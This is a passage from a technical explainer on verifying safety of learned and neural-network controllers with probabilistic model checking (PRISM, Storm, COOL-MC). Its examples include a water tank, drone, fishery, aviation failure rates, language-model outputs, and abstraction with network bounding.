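The same work on infinite horizons shows how fragile long-run safety is. Suppose a system has a safe region it never leaves, and we change it so that at each step, with a tiny probability δ, it jumps to a random state that may be outside the safe set. This changes any single step by at most the order of δ. But the system can now leave every safe region, so the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0, however small δ is.

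If a burst pipe that floods the tank with probability 10⁻¹² per step is added to the model of the repaired tank policy, the invariant becomes false and P[F fail] goes from 0 to 1, while P[F≤100 fail] goes from 0 to about 10⁻¹⁰. Only the bounded probability changes in proportion to the change in the model. Dropping the horizon therefore makes a probability bound as sensitive to rare events as the invariant.

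The modeller can also limit the noise. If no gust can move the drone by more than 4 metres, the drone stays within 4 metres of the centre forever, so A[G ¬fail] is true. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* studies systems whose disturbances come from a known compact set and may take values arbitrarily close to any point of it. For these systems, the paper strengthens its result about almost-sure safety by showing that if any state has a positive probability of staying safe forever, the safe set contains a robust invariant set. This is a non-empty set of states that no sequence of disturbances from the known set can push the system out of.

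The paper uses this result to combine the two kinds of requirement. It first computes a robust invariant set. For starting states outside the set, it then certifies that the system reaches the set within K steps, without failing on the way, with probability at least (1 − η)ᴷ. The system stays safe once it is in the set, so (1 − η)ᴷ is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. With η = 0.001 and K = 10, the bound is about 0.99.

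Whether to limit the noise depends on what the modeller knows. Real gusts have a maximum strength, and modellers usually choose a normal distribution for convenience, not because they believe gusts can be arbitrarily strong. But a proof for gusts of up to 4 metres doesn't cover stronger ones, and a modeller who picked 4 metres because it made the proof work has learned very little from it.

### Policies that sometimes take every action

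A policy that samples its actions from a softmax violates the invariant whenever any sequence of actions could lead to failure. The tank example shows that this can happen even when the actual risk is very small. Suppose a randomised version of the repaired policy takes the wrong action, "fill", with a probability of only 10⁻⁹ in M and in H.

An overflow now needs two rare events. Either a double fill at L takes the water to H and the policy then fills by mistake, or the policy fills by mistake at M and the fill happens to be a double one. Each combination has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ per visit to L. (Two mistakes in a row, at M and then at H, are a thousand times less likely still.) The three policies compare as follows:

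| Policy | A[G ¬fail] | P[F≤100 fail] | P[F fail] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | false | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| Repaired | true | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired, with random mistakes | false | 10⁻¹³ | 1 |

The randomised policy is half a billion times less likely than the faulty one to overflow within 100 steps. At one step per minute, its first overflow would take almost two billion years on average. Yet neither the invariant nor the probability of overflow with no time limit distinguishes it from the faulty policy.

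P≤p[F≤k fail] is the more sensible requirement for a policy that will keep choosing actions at random after deployment. Part of the calculation is also more reliable than usual, because the developer can read the probability that the policy picks "fill" at H directly from the network's output, whereas the probability that a valve sticks has to be estimated.

If the deployed controller instead always takes its most probable action, it is again reasonable to require the invariant. The developer must then check that deterministic policy. Bacci and Parker, like Gross, consider only deterministic policies. The invariant may hold for the deterministic policy but not for the randomised policy from which it came. This matters if the controller keeps learning in operation, because learning algorithms often explore by taking random actions.

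### Requirements that are rates

Some requirements limit how often failure may occur, because every part of a machine can break. In a model where parts fail independently, there is always a path on which all of them fail at once, so every design violates the invariant. The regulator therefore has to decide how rare such a path must be.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for large transport airplanes, each such condition should have an average probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, though in practice a calculated value of up to three times that may be acceptable. At one step per minute, the faulty tank overflows at a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 30,000 times the aviation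 figure of 10⁻⁹.

The guidance traces the number to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them were due to the airplane's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that all catastrophic conditions together stayed below this limit proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA does not present this number as a goal for accident rates. It keeps the number because airplanes certified with it, together with the other rules, have been acceptably safe in service.

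Manufacturers cannot confirm such a rate by flight testing. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single airplane. They have to calculate the rate from a model of how parts fail, using tests to support individual steps of the analysis.

Because the calculation is uncertain, the FAA does not accept the number alone. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. This rule is close to an invariant. Suppose a monitor variable m counts the failed parts as 0, 1 or "2 or more", and a state is labeled "fail" if a catastrophe has occurred while m is 0 or 1. A[G ¬fail] then means that every path to a catastrophe includes at least two failures. Errors in the failure rates cannot affect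 whether this formula holds.

A rule that the FAA issued in August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), adds a requirement about hidden failures, which nobody notices when they occur. It limits the likelihood of a catastrophe that takes two failures, if one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight. In a worked example in the guidance, the analyst assumes that the hidden failure has already occurred. The remaining failures that could then complete the catastrophe should have a total probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. If a flight hour takes k steps, a rough translation into temporal logic is:

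```
A[ G ( hidden ⇒ P≤0.00001 [ F≤k catastrophe ] ) ]
```

This formula is an invariant whose condition on each state is a probability bound. The system must never be in a state where one component has silently failed and the risk over the next hour is above the limit. One can therefore choose between an invariant and a bound separately for each part of a requirement.

For learned controllers, Bacci and Parker use a bounded failure probability for similar reasons. They model controllers with unreliable actuators, which might ignore an action or execute it twice. The physical environment in their model is otherwise deterministic, so all the randomness comes from these faults. They want to find the starting states from which the probability of failure within k steps is below a threshold, and the highest value of that probability over a set of starting states.

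Not every fault falsifies an invariant. If the tank sometimes ignores "drain", the water stays at the same level, the repaired policy chooses "drain" again, and no path leads to overflow. If the tank sometimes executes "fill" twice, the water can go from L to F in one step if at least one of the two fills is a double one. With a 1% chance of repeating a fill, the probability of overflow within 100 steps is about one in a million. Before giving up the invariant, it is therefore worth checking it with each type of fault separately to see which faults need a probability.

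### Adding the task

The invariant specifies only what must not happen, so a controller that does nothing often satisfies it. For example, a robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies "never collide". A bound on the probability of failure has the same weakness.

Rewards are a common way to train a controller to do its job, but Gross points out that a reward function only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a probability bound. The until formula P≥p[¬fail U goal], which control engineers call a reach-avoid property, requires the controller to reach the goal without failing first, with probability at least p.

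In the tank example, let the goal be a high water level, H. The repaired policy fills at L and drains at M, so it reaches H only when a double fill occurs. A double fill eventually occurs with probability 1, so the policy satisfies P≥1[¬fail U goal], but the average wait is about two million steps. With a horizon of 100 steps, the probability P[¬fail U≤100 goal] is only 5 × 10⁻⁵.

An eager policy that fills at both L and M does much better, reaching H within two steps with probability 1 − ε + ε², or about 0.999999. But it violates the invariant, because a double fill at M causes an overflow. No policy for this tank can both satisfy the invariant and reach H quickly, since filling at M is the only fast way up and always carries a risk of ε. The developer has to accept that risk, give up the goal or install a better inlet valve. A developer who checked only the invariant would have preferred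 the repaired policy without learning that it hardly ever reaches H quickly.

Ramponi and colleagues apply a bounded until formula to a fishery whose stock has fallen too low. The requirement is that the stock recover to a target range within five time steps, with a probability of at least 0.9, and stay within the permitted range until then. The target range is 150 to 400 units of fish, and the paper computes from which starting stocks each of three policies succeeds:

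- With a constant catch, set at the level that would be sustainable without randomness, no starting stock is enough.
- With a catch that shrinks in proportion to the stock when the stock is low, recovery succeeds from about 65 units upwards.
- With a complete stop to fishing, it succeeds from about 45 units upwards.

The complete stop gains little over the reduced catch, so the reduced catch may be the better choice economically. An invariant such as "the stock never falls below 150" would not have helped here, because it is already false at the start.

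The until operator in P≥0.99[¬fail U goal] imposes no condition after the goal, so a run in which a robot reaches its goal and then drives into a wall still satisfies ¬fail U goal. If the system keeps running, the developer should add an invariant or a bound for the time afterwards. The formula also applies a single 1% limit to runs in which the robot collides before reaching the goal and runs in which it gets stuck, so it allows collisions in up to 1% of runs. If collisions are much worse than getting stuck, they need a separate and stricter limit.

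| Situation | Suitable property |
|---|---|
| Failure is unacceptable, and the noise and faults in the model have known limits | A[G ¬fail] |
| It is known which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are | A[G ¬fail] |
| Noise is unlimited, or parts break at random | P≤p[F≤k fail], with k covering the whole period of use |
| The deployed policy chooses actions at random | P≤p[F≤k fail] |
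| Every run ends in a state where failure is no longer possible, unless it fails first | P≤p[F fail] |
| No single fault may cause failure, and combinations of faults must be rare | A[G ¬fail] with a monitor that counts faults, and P≤p[F≤k fail] |
| The controller must also complete a task | P≥p[¬fail U≤k goal], with a separate requirement for the time after the goal |

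## Running the check on a finite model

If a model has finitely many states and a computer can list them, a search determines whether A[G ¬fail] is true. The developer writes down the model and the properties, which is where most of the mistakes happen, and a model checker then runs the search.

### The tank in PRISM

A PRISM model consists of variables, whose values make up the state, and commands, which change them. A command starts with square brackets that may contain an action name. Then come a guard (the condition under which the command applies), an arrow and the possible updates with their probabilities. The new value of `level` is written `level'`. This is the tank with the faulty policy:

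```
dtmc

const double eps = 0.000001;

// the faulty policy
formula pick_fill  = (level=0 | level=2);
formula pick_drain = (level=1);

module tank
  level : [0..3] init 0;      // 0 = L, 1 = M, 2 = H, 3 = F
  stuck : bool init false;    // level 2 with a stuck valve is H′

  [fill]  pick_fill & level=0 -> 1-eps : (level'=1) + eps : (level'=2);
  [fill]  pick_fill & level=1 -> 1-eps : (level'=2) + eps : (level'=3);
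  [fill]  pick_fill & level=2 -> (level'=3);
  [drain] pick_drain & (level=1 | level=2) & !stuck -> (level'=level-1);
  [drain] pick_drain & level=2 & stuck -> (level'=3);
  []      level=3 -> true;
endmodule

label "fail" = level=3;
```

The keyword `dtmc` stands for discrete-time Markov chain, and the update `true` leaves everything unchanged. The two formulas encode the policy. For the repaired policy, they become `(level=0)` and `(level=1 | level=2)`. Setting both to `true` and replacing `dtmc` with `mdp` gives a model of the tank with all choices open.

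The properties go into a second file. The correct answers for the two policies are:

| Property | Faulty policy | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|
| `A [ G !"fail" ]` | false | true |
| `P>=1 [ G !"fail" ]` | false | true |
| `P=? [ F<=100 "fail" ]` | 0.00005 | 0 |
| `P=? [ F "fail" ]` | 1 | 0 |

PRISM's *Syntax And Semantics* allows all four forms. The first is more useful in practice than the second because, when the property is false, the checker also returns a path to the failure.

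The other widely used program is Storm, an open-source model checker that developers can call from Python. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains that Storm reads properties in PRISM's notation. The tutorial shows queries about probabilities, expected rewards and trade-offs between several goals, but none with A or E, so it is safer to write the invariant in Storm as `P<=0 [ F "fail" ]`.

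### The search

The procedure needs a queue of states to examine and a record of the states it has already met:

```
put the initial state into the queue and into the record
while the queue is not empty:
    take the first state s from the queue
    if s carries the label "fail": print the path to s and stop
    compute the policy's action a in s
    for every state t with Tr(s, a)(t) > 0:
        if t is not in the record:
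            add t to the queue and the record, and note that t came from s
print "A[G ¬fail] is true"
```

For the faulty tank policy, the search starts with L, where the policy fills, and adds M and H. At M the policy drains, which leads back to L, which is already in the record. At H the policy fills, so the search adds F. F is next in the queue and has the label fail. Following the notes backwards from F gives H and then L, so the counterexample is L, H, F. Because the queue is first-in, first-out, no path to failure is shorter.

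For the repaired policy, the search again adds M and H. From M the water returns to L, and from H it returns to M. The queue is then empty, so the invariant holds, and the search has evaluated the policy three times. The search never reaches F or H′. It treats the double fill, which has a probability of one in a million, like any other step.

Each reachable state enters the queue at most once, and the search examines each transition at most once, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of reachable states and transitions. But the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Ten variables with ten values each can produce ten billion states. An older page of the PRISM manual put the limit of the default method at 10 to 100 million states on a typical PC, because the program stores several numbers for every state.

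Model checkers can handle larger models by storing them as decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent repeated structure only once. In an example from Volk and colleagues, a diagram with 946 nodes holds all 44,954 transitions of a children's board game model with 22,469 states. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, decision diagrams work well for regular models and often badly for models with many distinct probabilities. A neural network's decisions may have little regularity to exploit.

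The search stops only if the number of reachable states is finite. A variable that counts steps without an upper limit makes every state new, so the search for a safe policy would run until the computer ran out of memory.

### Exact verdicts and rounded probabilities

The search never adds or multiplies probabilities. It only tests whether each one is above 0, so no rounding error can build up along a path. The same idea lets a model checker find every state from which the probability of failure is exactly 0 or exactly 1. PRISM calls the two algorithms Prob0 and Prob1. On a finite Markov chain they work as follows:

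1. Search backwards from the failure states. Every state that this search does not meet has no path to failure, so its probability is 0.
2. Search backwards from the states with probability 0, without passing through failure states. Every state that this search does not meet has probability 1, because a run from it can never enter a region where failure is impossible.

In the faulty policy's chain, the first search reaches every state, including H′, so no state has probability 0 of reaching `fail`. The second search therefore has no states to start from, and every state has probability 1. PRISM can return 1 for `P=? [ F "fail" ]` without any arithmetic.

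PRISM has to calculate probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 numerically. With a horizon of k steps, it multiplies a vector by the transition matrix k times, so the only error comes from rounding. Without a horizon, it has to solve a system of linear equations, normally by iteration. It starts with a guess and repeatedly updates each state's value from the values of its successors until the values hardly change. According to PRISM's *Solution methods and options*, it stops by default when the largest relative change in a round is below 10⁻⁶, and reports an error if this has not happened after 10,000 rounds.

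A small change between rounds doesn't imply that the value is close to the correct answer. For the faulty tank, the correct answer is 1. If the developer switches off Prob0 and Prob1 with `-nopre`, the value at L starts at 0 and rises by about 10⁻⁶ every two rounds. After 10,000 rounds it has reached about 0.005, and PRISM stops with an error. With a higher limit on rounds, the relative test would stop the iteration at about 0.5. If the developer chose to test the absolute change instead, the iteration would stop after about four rounds, with an answer of 0.000002.

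PRISM offers interval iteration to guard against stopping too early. This method computes one sequence of values from below and another from above, and stops when the two are close. For the faulty tank, the upper sequence would stay at 1 while the lower one rose slowly from 0, so the gap would show that the calculation was not finished. PRISM can also calculate without rounding if run with the `-exact` switch, but only for relatively small models.

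In ordinary use the errors are much smaller. Volk and colleagues computed the highest possible chance of winning their board game with three methods and got 0.63135730, 0.63135731 and 0.63135767. Such differences matter only if the true probability is very close to the limit in the requirement. Still, *Symbolic Model Checking of DTMCs with Exact and Inexact Arithmetic* (Wimmer, Kortus and colleagues, 2007) identifies numerical instability as an additional source of inconsistent results in probabilistic model checking.

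Rounding can also hide a violation of the invariant. If the probability of failure is 10⁻²⁰, `P=? [ G !"fail" ]` may return exactly 1, because ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers are too coarse near 1 to represent 1 − 10⁻²⁰. They are much finer near 0, so `P=? [ F "fail" ]` can return 10⁻²⁰. It is therefore better to compute the probability of failure when a number is needed, and to check A[G ¬fail] directly when the question is whether the invariant holds.

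### When the policy is a neural network

The tank's policy fits into two lines of PRISM, but a neural network does not. COOL-MC, the software that Gross uses, connects trained policies to Storm, so the developer writes only the MDP in PRISM's language. COOL-MC then builds the induced chain by the search described above. Starting from the initial state, it runs the network on each state's variables and adds only the successors of the action the network selects. Storm then checks the finished chain.

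The network can have any number of layers, because COOL-MC only evaluates it and never analyses its weights. Two networks that select the same actions get the same result even if their weights differ. The drawback is that COOL-MC has to visit every reachable state individually, so the method works only for finite models.

When the network chooses an unavailable action, COOL-MC replaces it with the alphabetically first available one, so the developer verifies the network together with this rule. Suppose the tank has a third action, "flush", which is unavailable at H, and the network gives it the largest number there. COOL-MC then chooses "drain" over "fill", and the invariant holds. But the software in the real tank may use a different rule, for example taking the available action with the next-largest number. If that action is "fill", the tank overflows even though the check passed.

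The verdict can even depend on the names of the actions. If the developer renames "drain" to "release", "fill" comes first alphabetically, and the same network now violates the invariant. To avoid this problem, the developer can either build the same rule into the deployed controller, or confirm that the network never selects an unavailable action in any reachable state, in which case the rule has no effect.

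### Randomised policies

Earlier versions of COOL-MC checked a randomised policy by always taking its most probable action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, check the randomised policy itself. In each state, their method explores the successors of every action to which the policy gives positive probability. It then calculates the probabilities of the induced chain with the formula from the first section.

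They trained policies for three small games and compared three calculations. The first follows only the most probable action, and the second is the new method. The third ignores the policy and computes the highest probability that any policy could achieve. The times include building the model:

| Game and event | Most probable action | Random policy | Best of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the player crosses the road | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) | 1.0 (496 states, 0.06 s) |
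| Crazy Climber: the player ever collides | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 0.4 s) |
| Avoidance: a collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) | 1.0 (15,625 states, 2.0 s) |

The random policies reach 4 to 25 times as many states as their deterministic versions. Gross and Spieker report that checking takes a negligible part of the time. Storm builds all 15,625 states of Avoidance in two seconds without a policy, so presumably nearly all of the 22 minutes goes into evaluating the network and adding its choices to the model.

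In Crazy Climber, the deterministic version of the policy never collides, while the random version collides with probability 1. Gross and Spieker take this as evidence that their method is more precise, and it does show that we can't assume a verdict on one version holds for the other. But we can learn little from this probability about how dangerous the random policy is, since even the tank policy with very rare random mistakes has a long-run failure probability of 1. A query with a horizon, like the one for Avoidance, would have been more informative.

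A very small positive probability could also appear as 0.0 in a table. The query `P<=0 [ F "coll" ]` would show whether this value is exactly zero.

Rounding inside the network can cause a similar problem. In exact arithmetic, a softmax never gives an action probability 0, but with 32-bit numbers a probability far below 10⁻⁴⁵ becomes exactly 0, and the method then leaves the action out. The verdict is correct for a controller that rounds the same way, but may be wrong for one that runs the network at higher precision.

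The 2025 paper on noisy quantum policies builds its chains the same way, but Gross's 2026 study returns to deterministic policies.

### Text from a language model

A large language model also makes random choices step by step, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats this process as a Markov chain in which the state is the text so far and each step adds a token.

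The chain is a tree that grows too fast to build in full. With 32,000 possible tokens, it has about 3 × 10²² continuations of length five. The method therefore stops after a fixed number of tokens, L. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k of them. The remaining probability goes to a placeholder state, where the run ends.

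Each remaining text gets a score, such as the balance of male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability that the score ever meets a condition. In one experiment, several models added five tokens to "The player won because", with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the probability of a male-leaning text was 3.65%, compared with 0.3% for a female-leaning one. The larger of the two trees had about 260,000 states. Building it took more than six hours, and checking it with Storm took another seven.

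The cut tree is an under-approximation, a model that may lack some behaviours of the real system, so the check can disprove the invariant but not prove it. If the tree contains a path to a forbidden text, the language model can produce that text, and the invariant is false. If the tree contains no such path, a forbidden text may still begin with one of the discarded tokens.

The discarded part can be large. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, only about a third is left after five tokens. Where the limit k takes effect before the threshold is reached, even less may be left. Gross and colleagues tested the effect of k on Gemma-2B, with continuations of two tokens and α = 0.9. Reducing k from 32,000 to 9 shrank the tree from 9,637 states to 499 and lowered the computed probability of a male-leaning text from 0.005 to 0.004. That is a good approximation for a study of bias, but it may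 not be good enough for an invariant, because safety requirements often concern improbable continuations.

The computed probability of failure is a lower bound on the true probability for texts of up to L tokens if the developer does not label the placeholder "fail", and an upper bound if they do. Computing both gives a range that contains the true value. Labelling the placeholder "fail" does not help to check the invariant, because the invariant is then false whenever any token with positive probability has been discarded.

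Truncation can also affect the results of queries with G. For Gemma-2B, with α = 0.6, k = 3 and ten tokens, the probability that a readability score always stays above a threshold was 1.58%. If each step kept exactly 60% of the probability, only 0.6% would remain in the tree after ten tokens. The 1.58% may therefore mainly reflect how much probability remained after truncation, with the placeholder counting as a violation.

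Many systems that run language models discard improbable tokens before drawing the next one. If such a system uses the same α and k as the search, the tokens that the search cuts can never occur. The search then covers every text that the system can produce from that prompt within L tokens, and a passing verdict is valid for all of them.

### Modelling errors that make the invariant pass

A mistake in the model that makes the invariant wrongly pass is harder to find than one that causes a false alarm, because only a false alarm comes with a counterexample to check by hand. Three mistakes of the first kind are easy to make in the tank model.

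The developer might write `label "fail" = level>3`. Because `level` never exceeds 3, no state has the label and every policy passes, including the faulty one. The result looks the same as a correct pass, in which the search also finds no state with the label. To detect this error, the developer can check `E [ F "fail" ]` on the MDP with all choices open. For the tank it should be true, with a path such as L, M, H, F. If it is false, either the label is wrong or no controller could cause a failure, and in both cases a pass would not be evidence of the policy's quality.

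The second mistake is leaving a state with no applicable command, which is called a deadlock. Suppose the developer copies the faulty policy into the model but forgets what it does at H, and writes `pick_fill = (level=0)`. Neither action then applies at H. By default, PRISM repairs a deadlock by adding a loop from the state to itself. The water in the model then stays at H forever, and A[G ¬fail] is true, even though the real controller fills at H and causes an overflow. PRISM prints a warning, but it is easy to miss in a long log.

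Checking `E [ F "deadlock" ]`, which uses PRISM's built-in label "deadlock", shows whether a deadlock is reachable and, if so, gives a path to it. The switch `-nofixdl` makes PRISM report an error instead of adding a self-loop. Some deadlocks are intentional, for example at the end of a game. Writing the self-loops for these states explicitly, as the tank model does for F, means that any remaining deadlock is a mistake.

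The third mistake is to leave out an initial state. If a variable has no declared initial value, PRISM uses the lowest number in its range, or `false` for a Boolean such as `stuck`. The modeled tank then starts at L with a working valve. If operators sometimes switch on the real tank when it is nearly full and the valve is stuck, those runs start in H′, where even the repaired policy cannot prevent an overflow. The search never examines that state.

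When PRISM builds a model, it prints the number of initial states next to the total number of states. For the repaired policy, the output should be 3 states, 1 of them initial. If the developer adds H′ as a second starting point, PRISM finds 5 states, 2 of them initial, and the invariant is false because of the path H′, F. The MDPs in Gross's work have only one initial state, so to cover several starting points the developer needs to add an initial state that moves to each of them with positive probability.

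## Abstracting a continuous system so that a proof carries over

The search in the previous section visits reachable states one at a time, so it works only if there are finitely many of them. A controller that reads a position, a speed or an angle has infinitely many possible inputs. Rounding the inputs doesn't help much, because four variables stored as 32-bit numbers still have 2¹²⁸ combinations (about 3 × 10³⁸). Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared abstraction with listing every state, rounded to three decimal places. The comparison ended after six time steps because listing the states for longer horizons took more than five hours.

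Testing a controller on a grid of sample points leaves its behavior between them unchecked. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) plot an aircraft controller that appears to give the same advice throughout a region, but they warn that the plot guarantees nothing about the points between those they evaluated.

The usual solution is to group states, so that each abstract state stands for a set of real ones. The simplest abstract state is a box, which gives a range for every variable, such as "distance between 20 and 30 metres, speed between 5 and 6 metres per second". The model checker then searches boxes instead of individual states.

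### When a proof carries over

An abstract model is useful for proving safety if it meets three conditions:

- Every initial state of the real system belongs to an initial abstract state.
- If the real system can move from state s to state t, and s belongs to the abstract state B, then the model has a transition from B to an abstract state that contains t.
- An abstract state carries the label "fail" if at least one of its members does.

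Such a model is an over-approximation, meaning it contains every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. So if A[G ¬fail] is true in the model, it is also true in the real system.

To prove this, suppose that the real system violates the invariant. Then some path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ starts in an initial state and ends in a failure state. s₀ belongs to an initial abstract state B₀. Because the real system can move from s₀ to s₁, the model can move from B₀ to some B₁ that contains s₁. Repeating this argument gives a path B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ in the model, where each Bᵢ contains sᵢ. Since sₙ is a failure state, Bₙ carries the label "fail", so the model violates the invariant too. Therefore, if the model satisfies the invariant, the real system does as well.

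The proof doesn't use probabilities, so a step can result from chance, a human operator or a sensor error, as long as the model has a transition for it. If the system has continuous noise, the model's transitions have to cover every point in the support of the noise.

The relation between the two systems is a version of what computer scientists call simulation. *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca, 2014) uses the classical definition, in which a state and its counterpart must have exactly the same labels. Every CTL formula that uses only the quantifier E, and negation only on labels, then carries over from the simulated system to the one that simulates it. Conversely, formulas that use only A carry over from the simulating system, here the abstract model, to the real system. Formulas with E do not carry over in this direction, because the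 path that satisfies them may use transitions that only the model has. For example, an abstract model may satisfy E[F goal] even though the real robot cannot reach its goal.

### A false alarm in the tank

The converse of the result is false, as the tank example shows. Take the repaired policy, which drains at H, and merge H with H′, the state in which the water is high and the valve is stuck. The abstract model has these transitions:

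```
{L}       --->  {M}  or  {H, H′}
{M}       --->  {L}
{H, H′}   --->  {M}  or  {F}
{F}       --->  {F}
```

The merged state needs an arrow to M because H leads there, and an arrow to F because H′ leads there. The abstract model therefore has the path L, {H, H′}, F, which makes A[G ¬fail] false. But this path is a spurious counterexample: the real tank cannot follow it, because only H′ leads to F and no run from L reaches H′.

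The same merger also loosens a probability bound. The abstract model is an MDP because the merged state has two possible continuations and the model does not determine which applies. If the worse one always applies, the tank overflows whenever a double fill occurs at L, as under the faulty policy. The abstract model's maximum probability of overflow is therefore about 5 × 10⁻⁵ within 100 steps and 1 with no step limit, while the true probability is 0 in both cases.

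If an over-approximation contains a path to failure, the result is inconclusive until someone checks whether the real system can follow that path. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that better tools cannot remove this limitation altogether. Exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

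Merging more states can remove a false alarm. Suppose the tank model has only two abstract states, {L, M, H} and {H′, F}. Under the repaired policy, L, M and H lead only to one another, so the only arrow from {L, M, H} goes back to itself, not to {H′, F}, which is labelled "fail". This proves the invariant with half as many states as the model that produced the false alarm.

### Sets that stop growing

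The set {L, M, H} is an inductive invariant, which means that it contains every initial state and no failure state, and that no single step leads out of it. Every run starts in the set, so by induction a run of any length stays there and never fails.

A set with no failure states isn't necessarily inductive. For example, {L, M, H, H′} isn't inductive because H′ leads to F.

One way to find an inductive invariant is to start with the initial states and keep adding successors until nothing new appears. On a finite model this always ends. On a continuous one it may not, even if the system is perfectly safe. Take the weaker of the two drone controllers from the earlier section, which corrects half of the deviation from the centre line at each step, and suppose that no gust moves the drone by more than 2 metres. If the drone can be up to r metres from the centre now, it can be up to r/2 + 2 metres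 away after the next step. Starting from the centre, the largest possible distance develops like this:

```
exact:                          0, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75, 3.875, …
rounded up to whole metres:     0, 2, 3, 4, 4
```

The exact distance approaches 4 metres but never reaches it, so the set of reachable positions grows at every step and the procedure runs forever. With rounding, the procedure stops at 4 metres, because 4/2 + 2 is 4 again. The walls are 6 metres from the centre, so the drone is safe for all time. A coarser description can therefore prove safety when the procedure would never finish with an exact one, as long as the coarser description doesn't include a failure state.

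Bacci uses this idea for neural networks. The program computes a sequence of sets S₀, S₁, S₂, …, where S₀ contains the initial states and each later set contains everything reachable in one step from the one before. It stops with a proof when, for some k, two conditions hold:

```
invariant:   Sₖ is contained in the union of S₀, …, Sₖ₋₁
safe:        none of the sets S₀, …, Sₖ contains a failure state
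```

The union of S₀, …, Sₖ₋₁ is then an inductive invariant, because a step from any of these sets leads into the next, and the union already contains Sₖ. If the program runs out of time before the sets stop growing, it has proved only that the system doesn't fail within the steps it has covered.

### Bounding a network over a region

To build such sets, a program has to determine which actions the policy might take anywhere in a region, without evaluating it at every point. Most networks in this field consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0.

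The method that requires the least computation propagates intervals through the network. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 2 and two neurons that compute x + 1 and x. Its output is the first neuron's value minus the second's, and a positive output means "brake". The output is 1 for every x, so the controller always brakes, but interval arithmetic cannot prove this. The neurons' values lie in [1, 3] and [0, 2], so it bounds the output between 1 − 2 = −1 and 3 − 0 = 3, which includes negative numbers. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent, although both depend on the same x.

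Splitting the region reduces the error. If the program cuts the range of x into four pieces of length ½, the interval for each piece runs from ½ to 1½, which is enough to confirm that the controller always brakes.

Linear bounds avoid much of this splitting. Each neuron gets a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the network's input instead of fixed numbers. In the example, the program can subtract x from x + 1 and get exactly 1. An error arises only where a ReLU neuron's input can be negative or positive. If this input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the neuron's output is at least 0, at least z and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For an input between −1 and 1, the upper bound at z = 0 is ½, although the true output is 0. Bacci and Parker used these three inequalities in their 2020 study. Current tools also adjust the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible, and they process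 many regions in parallel on graphics processors.

An exact alternative is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU neuron gets a variable that is 0 if the neuron is active and 1 if it is not. For a neuron with input z and output y, the constraints are:

```
0 ≤ y − z ≤ M · v
0 ≤ y     ≤ M · (1 − v)          v is 0 or 1
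```

If v is 0, the constraints force y = z. If v is 1, they force y = 0 and allow only inputs z that are not positive. The drawback is that a network with two layers of 64 neurons has 2¹²⁸ conceivable combinations of active and inactive neurons. A solver can usually, but not always, rule out most of them in large groups. The constant M has to be at least as large as any value that can occur, and Bacci either derives it from the reachable ranges or finds it empirically. If M is too small, the constraints exclude real behaviour and the proof no longer carries over.

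With bounds on the outputs, a program can determine where the policy takes a particular action. Bacci and Parker add a final layer whose output is negative if the network chooses action a and positive if it doesn't. For each region there are three possible results:

- The upper bound is below 0, so the policy takes action a everywhere in the region.
- The lower bound is above 0, so the policy never takes action a there.
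- The bounds lie on either side of 0, so the program splits the region and examines the parts separately.

This procedure is a form of branch and bound. A region that contains part of the boundary between two actions stays undecided however small it gets, so the program has to stop splitting at some minimum size. The model must then allow both actions throughout that region.

Katz and colleagues save time by first evaluating the network at the corners of a region. If two corners give different actions, the region must be split, so they skip the slower verification tool. With this shortcut, dividing the inputs of their aircraft networks took about 11 minutes. Splitting undecided regions along every dimension took 42 minutes, and they estimated that a uniform grid of the smallest regions would take almost four and a half hours.

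### Computing the successors

Once the policy's action in a region is known, the program has to enclose every state that can follow. For boxes, interval arithmetic is again the simplest method. If a car's position is between 0 and 10 metres and its speed is between 20 and 21 metres per second, its position a tenth of a second later is between 2 and 12.1 metres.

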